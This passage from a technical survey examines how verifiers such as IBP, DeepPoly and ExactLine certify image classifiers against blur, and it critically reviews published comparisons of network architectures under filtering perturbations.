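The triangle relaxation loosens the bounds when two neurons should cancel. Suppose two filters respond to the same edge, so both have the value 2*z* − 1 before their ReLUs, and the margin is 0.2 + *y*₁ − *y*₂, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the ReLU outputs. These outputs are always equal, so the true margin is 0.2 at every blur strength. But the relaxation bounds each ReLU separately, so at *z* = 0.5 it allows *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₂ = 0.5, which lowers the bound on the margin to −0.3.

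Methods that need less computation give looser bounds in this example. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines of the triangle. With either line, its lower bound on the margin is −0.8, the same as plain IBP's. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepPoly as mathematically identical to CROWN.

Cutting the range of *z* at 0.5 solves the problem for linear relaxation, because both ReLUs are off in the lower half and on in the upper half, so the two formulas cancel again. IBP needs no further cuts in the lower half, but in the upper half it still bounds the two equal outputs independently, so it has to cut that half into at least six equal pieces to get a lower bound above zero.

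Other relaxations constrain neurons jointly. Maleki and colleagues add variables for the products of selected pairs of neurons and constrain each product to be consistent with its factors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this certified more images than the triangle relaxation alone and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. Their tests used independent pixel noise, so it is unknown how much the extra constraints would help against blur.

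### Blurring before or after a convolution

Which first-layer ReLUs become unstable under a blur? For convolutional layers, some algebra gives a simple answer. Let *W* be a filter of the network that moves in steps of one pixel (stride 1), and let *K* be the blur kernel. If *i*, *k* and *m* each stand for a pair of coordinates, then

$$\big((I*K)*W\big)[i] = \sum_{m}\sum_{k} I[i+k+m]\,K[k]\,W[m] = \big((I*W)*K\big)[i]$$

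because the double sum stays the same when *K* and *W* trade places. Colour doesn't disturb this, since the same blur acts on every channel. Neither does the filter's offset, since averaging a constant with weights that sum to 1 returns the constant.

The layer therefore responds to a blurred picture with a blurred copy of its response to the sharp one. If *F* is the map of responses to the sharp picture and *P* is the full blur, the map at strength *z* is

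$$F(z) = (1-z)\,F + z\,(F*P)$$

As the blur increases, each neuron's response moves from its original value towards the average of the responses around it. Its ReLU is unstable if the response starts and ends with opposite signs. Blurring the response map once is enough to count the unstable units in the first layer, without running a verifier.

Filters that detect fine detail are the most likely to have responses that cross zero, because those responses alternate in sign over short distances. For example, in a picture of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with brightness alternating between 0.2 and 0.8, the filter (−1/2, 1, −1/2) gives 0.6 on bright stripes and −0.6 on dark ones. A horizontal blur over three pixels replaces the response at a bright stripe with the average of the three nearest responses, (−0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.2. The neuron's value falls from 0.6 to −0.2 and crosses zero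 at *z* = 0.75. At the same stripe, the response of a coarse filter that averages three pixels only rises from 0.4 to 0.53, so it doesn't cross zero.

A three-pixel blur multiplies the contrast of stripes perpendicular to it by a factor that depends on their period, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The factor is 0.80 for a period of eight pixels, 0.33 for four and 0 for three. For a period of two it is −0.33, so bright and dark swap places. Stripes parallel to the blur keep their full contrast. A network could therefore become robust to horizontal blur by relying on horizontal stripes and edges, but this would make it very vulnerable to vertical blur.

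A filter that is less sensitive to blur can still have looser bounds. In the striped picture, the blur lowers bright pixels by 0.4 and raises dark ones by 0.4. For the fine filter, these changes all shift the output in the same direction, so the interval width of 0.8 is correct. For the coarse filter, they partly cancel, and intervals give a width of 0.4 when the true width is 0.13. Plain IBP therefore overstates the coarse filter's sensitivity to blur unless the verifier merges the first two linear layers.

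Architecture only partly determines whether a network's filter responses are fine or coarse, because a 3 × 3 filter can produce either, depending on its trained weights. A designer can force coarse responses by placing a fixed averaging step before the first ReLU, but this step also removes detail the classifier may need.

### Strides, borders and the first ReLU

The formula for *F*(*z*) describes the first convolution, and several things stop it from extending through the whole network.

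A ReLU doesn't commute with blur. At a dark stripe in the example, the three nearest responses are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. Blurring first averages them to 0.2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The two orders agree when all the responses that the blur mixes have the same sign, so the second layer receives an approximately blurred map in smooth regions and a distorted one near edges.

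A layer with stride 2 keeps only every second response in each direction. The formula still holds for each remaining neuron, but its average includes neighbours that the layer has discarded. In the striped picture, the remaining responses might be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Blurring that row gives 0.6 again, although the correct value for the blurred picture is −0.2. Striding has the advantage of reducing the number of ReLUs, by a factor of four for stride 2.

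Fully connected layers have no such structure, because each weight belongs to a fixed position in the image. The change in a neuron is *w*·*r*, and only the size of the weights limits it.

Near the border, zero padding makes the result depend on the order of the two convolutions. This affects a band as wide as the larger kernel's radius. With a 3 × 3 filter and a 9 × 9 blur, the band is four pixels wide and contains 44% of the positions in a 32 × 32 image, but only 7% in a 224 × 224 image. Each neuron's value before its ReLU is still an affine function of *z* in this band, so the border makes the response map harder to interpret without loosening the bounds.

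### Pooling, skip connections, normalisation and smooth activations

The table lists where IBP and linear relaxation lose precision for common layer types. "Exact" means the layer adds no error to the bounds it receives.

| Layer | Plain IBP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, fully connected, average pooling | loses cancellation between inputs | exact |
| Batch normalisation in a trained network | exact | exact |
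| Skip connection | loses cancellation between branches | exact at the addition |
| ReLU | exact for each neuron | exact only if stable |
| Sigmoid, tanh | exact for each neuron | small error on narrow ranges |
| Max pooling | exact for each window | exact only if one input is always largest |

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so a verifier can absorb it into the preceding convolution. It scales the computed and true ranges by the same factor and so doesn't affect tightness, though the added number can affect whether a ReLU is stable. Normalisation that computes its statistics from the current image is harder to bound because it divides by a quantity that depends on *z*.

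If a block with a skip connection computes −0.5*v* from its input *v*, the sum is 0.5*v*, so the true range halves. IBP bounds the two branches independently, which gives a range 1.5 times as wide as that of *v*. Linear relaxation combines the branches' formulas and correctly gets 0.5*v*. The skip branch has no ReLUs, so it adds no new error.

Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so linear relaxation is never exact for them, but its error shrinks quickly as the input range narrows. Over a range of width *h*, two parallel lines no more than about 0.024*h*² apart can enclose a sigmoid, whereas the triangle around an unstable ReLU can be *h*/4 thick. At *h* = 0.2, these values are about 0.001 and 0.05. This does not prove that sigmoid networks are easier to certify, because every sigmoid contributes some error, while most ReLUs contribute none.

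### Width and depth

How much does plain IBP lose over a whole network? Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure tightness as a ratio. They divide the width of the true output range by the width that IBP computes, so 1 is perfect and values near 0 are useless. Their theorems concern deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights *W*₁ to *W*<sub>L</sub> and no activation functions. If each input can move by ε in either direction, each output can move by the corresponding entry of

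$$\big|W_L\cdots W_1\big|\,\epsilon \quad\text{(true)}, \qquad |W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\epsilon \quad\text{(IBP)}$$

where |·| makes every entry positive. In the true formula, terms of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value. IBP removes the signs first.

With two layers, the expressions agree only if, for every input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer change the output in the same direction. When no entries are zero, the overall effect of a network with *d* inputs and *d* outputs has *d*² signs. Mao and colleagues prove that this condition leaves at most 2*d* − 1 of them free to choose, or 19 out of 100 when *d* = 10.

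At the start of training, weights are typically independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. For a two-layer linear network with *d*₁ hidden neurons, the expected true width divided by the expected IBP width is then

$$\tau(d_1) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d_1+1}{2}\right)}{d_1\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d_1}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d_1}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because it scales both widths equally.

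Depth loosens the bounds more. For a network of *L* layers whose narrowest hidden layer has *d* neurons, the tightness is at most τ(*d*) raised to the power ⌊*L*/2⌋. A six-layer network with at least 500 neurons per layer therefore has a tightness of at most 0.00018.

The theorems assume that all inputs vary independently, as with pixel noise, but the result for width also applies to blur. If a verifier merges the encoding of a one-variable blur with a random first layer, the merged layer has a single column of independent Gaussian weights. The formula holds for any number of inputs, including one, so τ(*d*₁) stays the same and width still loosens IBP's bounds.

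Splitting the interval of *z* into pieces repairs the loss with little computation, because IBP ranges in a linear network shrink in proportion to the range of *z*. At a tightness of 0.056, about 18 pieces are enough to make the IBP range in each piece as narrow as the true range over the whole interval. The six-layer network would need over 5,000 pieces.

Mao and colleagues also analyze ReLU networks, under stronger assumptions. They consider input changes too small to switch any ReLU on or off. Then a wide two-layer network is √2 times as tight as its linear counterpart, because about half the neurons are off, which halves the effective width. Unstable ReLUs therefore do not cause the looseness in these theorems. Measurements on a seven-layer convolutional network before training showed the same trends, with tightness declining polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

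Narrow layers can also loosen the bounds. Another theorem in the same paper considers a layer that compresses *d* inputs to *k* numbers along randomly oriented directions and then reconstructs them. If the data vary in only *k* directions, the reconstruction can be perfect for every picture in the data. But IBP makes the range of each pixel about 0.64*k* times wider when *d* is large, and even the best possible box grows in proportion to √*k*. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by copying each pixel. Since wide layers loosen the bounds before training and narrow layers can loosen them after it, the theory alone doesn't settle which width is best. Training also affects tightness, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.98 in measurements by Mao and colleagues, depending on the training method and the noise level.

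### Functions that no network can make easy

Baader and colleagues prove that, for some functions, no ReLU network that computes the function has exact bounds on every box of inputs. The table shows whether such networks exist for piecewise linear functions. The last entry comes from a later paper, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024). Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs jointly, so they can keep some of the dependence that the triangle relaxation loses.

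| Function | IBP | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, only rising or only falling | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, convex | not always | yes | yes |
| One variable, any shape | not always | open in 2023 | yes |
| Several variables | not always | not always | yes, for a fixed input set |

The failure of IBP on convex functions is an earlier result by Mirman and colleagues (2022), which Baader and colleagues report. IBP has no exact network for a function that turns around, such as |*z*|. This matters for blur, because a margin need not fall steadily as the blur increases. Suppose the margin rises from 0.3 at *z* = 0 to 0.8 at *z* = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.3. A simple network for it is

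$$0.8 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-z)$$

IBP lets both ReLUs reach 0.5 at once, so its lower bound is −0.2. The bound is exact when computed separately on each half of the range, where the margin only rises or only falls.

With several variables, even the triangle can give loose bounds for max(*x*, *y*), the operation inside max pooling. The usual network for it is *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). When *x* and *y* vary independently between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(*x*, *y*) avoids this looseness, whatever skip connections it has. On a line segment, the bounds can be exact. If *x* = *z* and *y* = 1 − *z*, with *z* between 0 and 1, the same network and triangle give the exact range, from 0.5 to 1.

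These limits apply to exact bounds. For any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are correct to within that tolerance. This 2020 result, which Baader and colleagues also cite, does not guarantee that the network is small or that training would find it.

A verifier also has to deal with the network it receives, which may be a poor encoding of its function. Let *u*₁ = ReLU(2*z* − 1) and *u*₂ = ReLU(1 − 2*z*) be two features of a blurred picture. As *z* goes from 0 to 1, the point (*u*₁, *u*₂) moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0), turns a corner and continues to (1, 0). Suppose later layers compute the margin

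$$|u_1 - 0.5| + |u_2 - 0.5| - 0.3$$

Along this path the margin never falls below 0.2. But a convex set that contains both ends of the path must also contain their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the margin would be −0.3. Any method that encloses the network in convex sets one layer at a time must therefore return *undecided*, however many neurons it considers together.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for any input set with more than one point, including a segment, and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network on which even the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation has at least that error. Considering several layers together helps only if the method covers all of them at once. If it covers a fixed fraction, say 90%, one can defeat it by adding enough layers that copy their input unchanged. The same limitation applies to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

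The same paper proves that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. But the construction adds a final stage that clips the outputs to their exact range, so one must know that range before building the network. Splitting is the practical alternative. In the example, cutting at *z* = 0.5 leaves two straight paths with no corner to fill in. The paper shows that splitting gives exact bounds whenever the image of each piece remains convex through every layer, which for a segment means that the path stays straight.

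### Exact answers along a segment

If a network consists of ReLUs and affine layers, its output along a segment is a chain of straight pieces. One can therefore compute it exactly instead of bounding it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called ExactLine that works through the network layer by layer:

1. Start with the whole segment as one piece. An affine layer maps a straight piece to a straight piece, so it adds no breakpoints.
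2. At a ReLU layer, find the values of *z* at which some neuron's input crosses zero within a piece, and cut the piece there.
3. At a max-pooling layer, cut wherever a different input becomes the largest in its window.
4. Continue with the next layer on each piece separately.

Batch normalisation counts as affine in a trained network, so the method covers most standard layers in image classifiers. It doesn't cover sigmoid or tanh, which are not piecewise linear.

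Between two breakpoints, the margin over each rival class changes linearly, so its minimum is at one of the ends. If the margins are positive at every breakpoint, including the two ends of the whole range, the picture is safe. If one is negative, that breakpoint is a counterexample. In the example with the corner, the first layer adds a breakpoint at 0.5 and the next adds breakpoints at 0.25 and 0.75. The margins at these three points and the two ends are, in order, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. All are positive, so running the network at these five points proves that it is safe.

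Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using ExactLine to look for counterexamples along lines before running a complete verifier that takes more computation. For a one-variable blur, the line is the entire input set, so the check is complete.

The running time depends on the number of pieces. For *l* ReLU layers with *d* neurons each, this number is at most on the order of *d*<sup>l</sup>, which would be impractical for a deep network, but in practice it is far smaller. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur found averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces between a black image and a test image. The algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input.

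Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, explain why the worst case is rare. A network with only 3*n* + 4 neurons can have an output that zigzags 2<sup>n</sup> times, but a little random noise in the weights destroys most of the zigzags. For randomly initialised networks, they prove that the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the line's length times the number of neurons. Intuitively, a typical neuron's input does not swing back and forth over its whole range, so it crosses the threshold only a few times and adds few breakpoints.

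Depth affects this result only by adding neurons. The theorem gives no guarantee after training, but in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of pieces along whole lines stayed close to the number of neurons.

These results give a rough estimate of how much computation an exact proof needs. CNN5, the network with three convolutional layers, has about 90,600 ReLUs for a 32 × 32 picture if its padding preserves the picture's size, and 72% of them are in the first layer. Changing that layer's stride from 1 to 2 would leave about 23,000 ReLUs in the whole network and should cut the expected number of pieces by roughly three quarters. A short blur segment would cross only some of those pieces. Stronger blur and higher-contrast pictures make the segment longer, so the proof takes more computation.

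The method quickly becomes impractical with more variables, and a universal 5 × 5 kernel has up to 25. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the expected number of linear regions for *N* neurons and *k* input variables is at most of the order of (*TN*)<sup>k</sup>/*k*!, where *T* is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. If *T* is 1 and there are 10,000 neurons, this comes to 10,000 for one variable, 50 million for two and over 160 billion for three.

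Input splitting, which Brückner and Lomuscio use, reaches the same conclusions without looking for breakpoints. Each split narrows the neurons' input ranges, which shrinks the triangle's error because the triangle is never thicker than a quarter of its input range. If the true margin is above zero everywhere, repeated splitting will eventually prove it. The method can stop early where the margin is large and concentrate on the perturbation strengths where it is small. It also works for sigmoid networks.

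### When architecture affects the verdict

For a one-variable blur and a verifier that has time to finish, loose bounds affect only the running time. The verifier may have to split the blur's range into thousands of pieces for a wide, deep network and only a few for a small one, but it reaches the correct answer for both. Architecture then changes the certified fraction only by changing what the network computes, for example how strongly it relies on fine detail. In Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 result, the verifier left no image undecided, so tighter bounds could not have changed the certified fraction.

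Loose bounds affect the verdict itself when the verifier can't split far enough, whether because it makes only a single pass, reaches its time limit, or faces a perturbation with many variables. Duong and colleagues' tests with completely free kernel entries left many problems undecided. An architecture could gain certificates in such tests without becoming more robust, by having fewer unstable ReLUs or fewer layers for the bounds to pass through. Certified training also usually computes its bounds in one pass at every step, so a layer that loosens them can influence which weights the network learns, even if an exact verifier checks the finished network.

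## What comparisons between architectures have found

Two groups have counted robustness certificates against blur for several kinds of network. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones and drew conclusions about architecture. Brückner and Lomuscio were testing a verification method, and their networks differ in data and training as well as architecture.

### Nine networks under the neighbourhood method

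Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested five networks on 50 MNIST digits and four on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each picture that a network classified correctly, they computed the neighbourhood ranges for a given kernel size and passed them to DeepPoly, which bounds the network's outputs in a single pass without splitting. The networks' names and sizes match those of ready-made networks in *ERAN*, a verification toolkit from ETH Zurich that includes DeepPoly. A name such as 6 × 100 gives the approximate number of layers, then the number of neurons in each. The table gives the toolkit's neuron counts in brackets.

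| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 50 (110), 3 × 100 (210), 6 × 100 (510), 9 × 200 (1,610) | ConvMaxPool (13,798) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 (410), 6 × 100 (610), 9 × 200 (1,810) | ConvMaxPool (53,938) |

The kernels ranged from about 3 × 3 to about 18 × 18. The highest certified fraction was 30%, for the MNIST ConvMaxPool network at size 3 × 3. That is 15 digits if the network classified all 50 correctly.

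Mziou-Sallami and Adjed concluded that convolutional networks are more robust to filtering. On MNIST, the advantage held mainly for kernels up to 13 × 13. They also concluded that fully connected networks become less robust as they gain neurons and layers. The exception was the smallest network, 3 × 50, whose score, unlike the others', did not fall for large kernels. They suggested that this network never learned the fine details of the digits, so filtering out those details does not affect it.

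### What a large kernel does to a digit

The results for large kernels have a simpler explanation. The neighbourhood method sets each pixel's lower limit to the darkest value in its neighbourhood. A digit is a thin bright stroke on a black background, so once the kernel is wider than the stroke, every neighbourhood contains a black pixel and every lower limit is zero. The set of allowed pictures then includes a completely black one.

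A large enough kernel can turn a picture of any digit black, and the network gives the black picture only one label. If that label is "1", the network can't be robust on any picture of a 2 or a 7, because the black picture is a counterexample. Only pictures of a single digit can be certified, which limits the certified fraction to about 10% if the ten digits are equally common. No digit has a stroke 13 pixels wide, so this limit certainly applies to 13 × 13 kernels, and for most digits it must apply to much smaller ones.

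Any certificates that the 3 × 50 network kept at these sizes were therefore for the same digit. Such certificates are hardly evidence of robustness to blur, since a real blur with weights that sum to 1 spreads the stroke's light over more pixels without removing it. Scores at these sizes are also of little use for judging the other networks.

### Why the convolutional networks scored higher

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed attribute the convolutional networks' advantage for small kernels to the convolution operation, which they say captures shapes, so filtering has little effect. But a convolutional layer only passes the blur on to later layers, which may well classify the blurred responses differently.

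The black background may have helped the convolutional networks instead. If a pixel's whole neighbourhood is black, both of its limits are zero and it can't change. With a small kernel, most of the background is fixed like this. A convolutional neuron that receives only fixed pixels has a single possible value, so DeepPoly makes no error there. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer receives all 784 pixels, including those near the stroke that can change. A convolutional network could therefore get more certificates without being any better at handling real blur. As the kernel grows, less of the background stays fixed, so this advantage should shrink, which fits the results. One would expect this pattern from the box alone, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

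Scores were higher overall on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger images (32 pixels wide instead of 28) and richer texture. The width of the ranges probably matters too. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so their ranges are narrow, whereas a pixel at the edge of a digit gets a range that runs almost from black to white.

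### Larger networks or looser proofs?

The certified fraction in this experiment counts both undecided images and images with a counterexample as uncertified, although the ETH Zurich toolkit reports them separately, as "Failed" and "Verified unsafe". A larger network could therefore score lower because it is less robust or because DeepPoly's bounds are looser on it.

There is some evidence for looser bounds. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which compares DeepPoly with another method, reports that the number of cases DeepPoly proves "reduces quickly when the network becomes larger". ETH Zurich also publishes results from PRIMA, a verifier that bounds several ReLUs jointly, for independent pixel noise on MNIST networks of the same width but different depths. Each row of the table covers the same 1,000 images, and the third column is an upper bound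 on how many the network could be robust on.

| Network | Noise | Possibly robust | Certified | Correct on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | ±0.026 | 842 | 510 | 960 |
| 9 × 100 | ±0.026 | 820 | 428 | 947 |
| 6 × 200 | ±0.015 | 901 | 690 | 972 |
| 9 × 200 | ±0.015 | 911 | 624 | 950 |

With 200 neurons per layer, going from six layers to nine reduced the number of certificates by 66, although the number of possibly robust pictures rose by 10. With 100 neurons per layer, certificates fell by 82 and possibly robust pictures by only 22. So most of the lost certificates are cases where the proof failed but no counterexample was found. The search may have missed some counterexamples, but this is the pattern one would expect if depth mainly loosened the bounds. Looser bounds may well have led to lost certificates in the blur experiment too, where DeepPoly was given a wider box for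 many pixels.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed say their results prove that complexity improves a model's accuracy but often harms its robustness. They don't report clean accuracy, and ETH Zurich's figures in the last column show that the larger of two of their networks is less accurate. The 9 × 200 network classifies 95.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 96.0% for the 6 × 100.

Size can't explain the whole ranking, since the MNIST ConvMaxPool network has more than eight times as many neurons as the largest fully connected one and still scored higher. But the two kinds of network differ in several ways at once, including the number of neurons, how the neurons connect, and the use of max pooling. Some comparisons between fully connected networks isolate one difference, since going from 3 × 50 to 3 × 100 changes only the width and going from 3 × 100 to 6 × 100 changes only the depth. The 9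 × 200 network differs from the others in both.

ETH Zurich lists all nine networks as trained without defences against perturbations, so defensive training can't explain the ranking. Other training choices might, and so might chance, since there is only one trained copy of each network. With 50 digit images, a single image changes a score by at least two percentage points.

### Four benchmarks with real blurs

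Brückner and Lomuscio tested their one-variable kernels on four benchmarks, three of which come from the annual verification competition. Each competition instance combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). Brückner and Lomuscio kept the networks and images but replaced the noise with blur or sharpening.

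- mnist_fc has three fully connected MNIST networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 ReLUs, and 45 instances in total.
- oval21 has three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with 3,172 to 6,756 activations, and 30 instances.
- sri_resnet_a is a residual network for CIFAR-10 with one convolutional layer, three residual blocks and two fully connected layers. It had adversarial training, and there are 72 instances.
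- resnet18 is the ResNet18 that they trained themselves on CIFAR-10, with 50 correctly classified pictures.

The tests covered box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles, each with kernel sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9 and strengths from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. This gave 120 settings per benchmark and 23,640 verification problems in total. The table lists the certified fractions for the most severe setting, size 9 at full strength, and identifies each motion blur by its direction in the image.

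| Perturbation | mnist_fc | oval21 | sri_resnet_a | resnet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 20% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Sharpening | 96% | 87% | 81% | 80% |
| Motion, vertical | 58% | 43% | 47% | 38% |
| Motion, horizontal | 80% | 60% | 51% | 34% |
| Motion, rising diagonal | 36% | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| Motion, falling diagonal | 29% | 47% | 29% | 42% |

The verifier had 1,800 seconds per problem and never ran out of time on any of the four benchmarks, so every failure is a specific blurred or sharpened picture that the network gets wrong. Differences between these scores therefore come from the networks, whereas in the DeepPoly experiment they may come from the verifier. One entry for sri_resnet_a lists 39 pictures as certified and 3 as unsafe, which doesn't add up to the total of 72. The 39 must be a misprint, probably for 69, because 63 of the same pictures are certified at twice the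 strength.

### Sharpening and the direction of blur

ResNet18 keeps 40 of its 50 certificates against full sharpening at size 9, but only 10 against full box blur. Brückner and Lomuscio suggest that blurring destroys information while sharpening emphasises texture and edges. The formulas support this. If *B* is the average over the box around each pixel, and *D* the average over the surrounding diamond, the two perturbations are

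$$\text{box blur: } I - z\,(I - B), \qquad \text{sharpening: } I + z\,(I - D)$$

At size 9, *B* averages 81 pixels and *D* averages 40 of the same ones, so *B* and *D* are usually similar. Blur and sharpening of the same strength therefore change a picture by similar amounts in nearly opposite directions. At full strength, blur removes the local contrast completely and sharpening roughly doubles it. If severity were measured only by how much the pixel values change, the two would be about equally severe.

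The differences between motion-blur angles are largest on mnist_fc. At size 9 and full strength, the verifier certified 36 of 45 instances against horizontal blur, 26 against vertical blur, and 16 and 13 against the two diagonals. Part of this gap, which Brückner and Lomuscio interpret as a weakness of the networks to blur at particular angles, comes from the kernels. A diagonal step is √2 times as long as a horizontal one, so a diagonal kernel of size 9 smears each point over 11.3 pixels, compared with 8 for a horizontal or vertical one.

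A diagonal kernel of size 7 smears the image over 8.5 pixels, which makes it a fairer comparison with the straight kernels of size 9. The verifier certified 30 and 22 of the mnist_fc instances for the two diagonals of this size, much closer to the 26 and 36 for straight blur. For ResNet18, it certified 21 and 19 instances for the diagonals and 19 and 17 for the straight kernels, so the diagonals did no worse. Length cannot explain the gap between horizontal and vertical blur on mnist_fc, since those kernels are equally long. That gap may come from the digits or from what these three networks learned about them.

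### The same networks under the neighbourhood method

Brückner and Lomuscio also ran the neighbourhood method on all four benchmarks with the same four kernel sizes. The verifier certified robustness in none of the 788 problems. It found counterexamples for 784 and timed out on the other 4.

This happens because the box of inputs is loose, although they attribute it to loose bounds. The box almost always contained a picture that the network really does misclassify, so a better verifier would not have helped. At size 3, for instance, the box contained a misclassified picture for all 50 ResNet18 pictures, although full-strength box blur of that size changes the label for only 18.

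The low scores of the fully connected networks in the DeepPoly experiment could have the same cause. The three mnist_fc networks are similar in kind, and each of their 45 instances had a counterexample even at size 3. The comparison is only suggestive because the networks and pictures are different, but it does mean that one can't attribute the low scores entirely to DeepPoly.

### Does blur matter more than model size?

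Brückner and Lomuscio state that kernel size and strength affected a model's verifiability much more than the model's size did. The table gives the certified fractions for box blur of size 9 as the strength increases.

| Strength | mnist_fc | oval21 | sri_resnet_a | resnet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 70% | 88% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 43% | 32% | 44% |
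| 1.0 | 20% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

The score falls by at least 57 points within each column, while the largest gap within a row is 21 points. Taken at face value, these differences support the claim.

The claim holds if "verifiability" means only that the verifier reaches a definite answer. Network size did not prevent this, since the verifier reached an answer for every ResNet18 problem, although those took longer. This result matters most for anyone who wants to certify large networks against a single type of blur.

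This experiment can't test the claim that size has little effect on robustness. The smallest networks classify digits and the largest classifies photographs. One of the CIFAR-10 benchmarks used adversarial training, which could hide a disadvantage of its architecture. The benchmarks also use different pictures, and some sets may be harder than others. If larger networks were less robust on the same pictures with the same training, these differences could cancel the effect.

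The gap between benchmarks also depends on the setting. For full-strength box blur of size 5, the certified fraction is 80% for mnist_fc and 44% for ResNet18. This 36-point gap is smaller than the 48-point drop for ResNet18 when the strength rises from 0.2 to 1.0 at the same kernel size.

The ranking of the CIFAR-10 benchmarks changes with perturbation strength. At strength 0.6, ResNet18 has the highest score and oval21 the lowest, but at strength 1.0 their positions are reversed. The same reversal occurs at kernel size 7. The samples are small, so the exact strength at which the two scores cross means little. But an architecture search that used only strength 1.0 could pick a different winner from one that used 0.6.

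Kernel size has much less effect than strength until the blur is strong. For ResNet18 at strength 0.4, the verifier certified 45, 42, 42 and 43 pictures as the box blur grew from size 3 to size 9. At full strength, it certified 32, 22, 14 and 10. At strength 0.4, the result still contains 60% of the sharp picture. A larger kernel spreads the other 40% more thinly, so the result looks like the original with lower contrast. At full strength, the result contains only the blurred picture, which loses more detail as the kernel grows.

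### Outlines instead of pixels

Some of the same researchers have studied contour classifiers, which take an object's outline as a sequence of points instead of a grid of pixels. Filtering an outline averages neighbouring points, which rounds off its corners. *A Novel System for Deep Contour Classifiers Certification Under Filtering Attacks* (Khalsi, Smati and colleagues, 2022) describes ContourCertif, which computes lower and upper bounds on these changes and uses them to certify the classifier, much as the neighbourhood method does for pixels.

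This kind of certificate covers smoothing of the outline, but not blur in the photograph that the outline came from. Blurring the photograph may change the outline completely differently from smoothing it, for example by making the extraction software merge two objects.

Khalsi, Sallami and colleagues (2022) compare contour classifiers with different architectures in *ContourVerifier*, but against rigid displacements such as rotation and translation. Smati, Khalsi and Sallami return to filtering in *Integrative System of Deep Classifiers Certification*, where they combine pictures with outlines, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MPEG7, a collection of object shapes. They conclude that combining the two kinds of input is useful for certification, but this result does not show which layers the classifier should have.

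Later work on blurred pictures hasn't filled the gap either. Duong and colleagues tested several kinds of network, but on five different benchmarks.

### Which claims survive

The evidence supports only a narrow version of the claim that convolutional networks do better. On each of two datasets, DeepPoly certified more images for one convolutional network than for several much smaller fully connected ones, when the kernel was small and every pixel could vary independently. The agreement between the datasets lends the result some support. But letting pixels vary independently creates boxes that consist mostly of images no blur produces, and no experiment has tested whether the result holds for one-variable blur on the same data.

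The finding that larger fully connected networks do worse is plausible for a verifier that makes a single pass, and the noise results suggest why. The finding may not hold for a verifier that splits the range of *z* until it reaches an answer. Whether larger networks are also less robust to real blur is still unknown.

Brückner and Lomuscio already have most of the data needed for a better test of depth. Their three mnist_fc networks use the same width and dataset but have 2, 4 and 6 layers. Every instance got a definite answer, so loose bounds could not distort the comparison. But the published tables combine the results, so they don't show how the 9 certificates against full box blur of size 9 are divided among the networks. Separate counts would allow a comparison of these three trained networks, but a general claim about depth would also require several trained copies of each and their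 clean accuracies.

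## Certified training and its cost in clean accuracy

All nine networks that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested were trained only on unperturbed images. *Certified training* incorporates the perturbations and a verifier's bounds on their effect into training. It can greatly raise certified accuracy, but it usually lowers clean accuracy and can favour one architecture over another.

### Training on the worst case

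Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a picture. With two classes and a margin *m*, the usual loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). It is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, and it grows steadily as the margin becomes more negative. To train for robustness, one replaces the loss on each picture *x* with the largest loss over the set *S*(*x*) of its perturbed versions:

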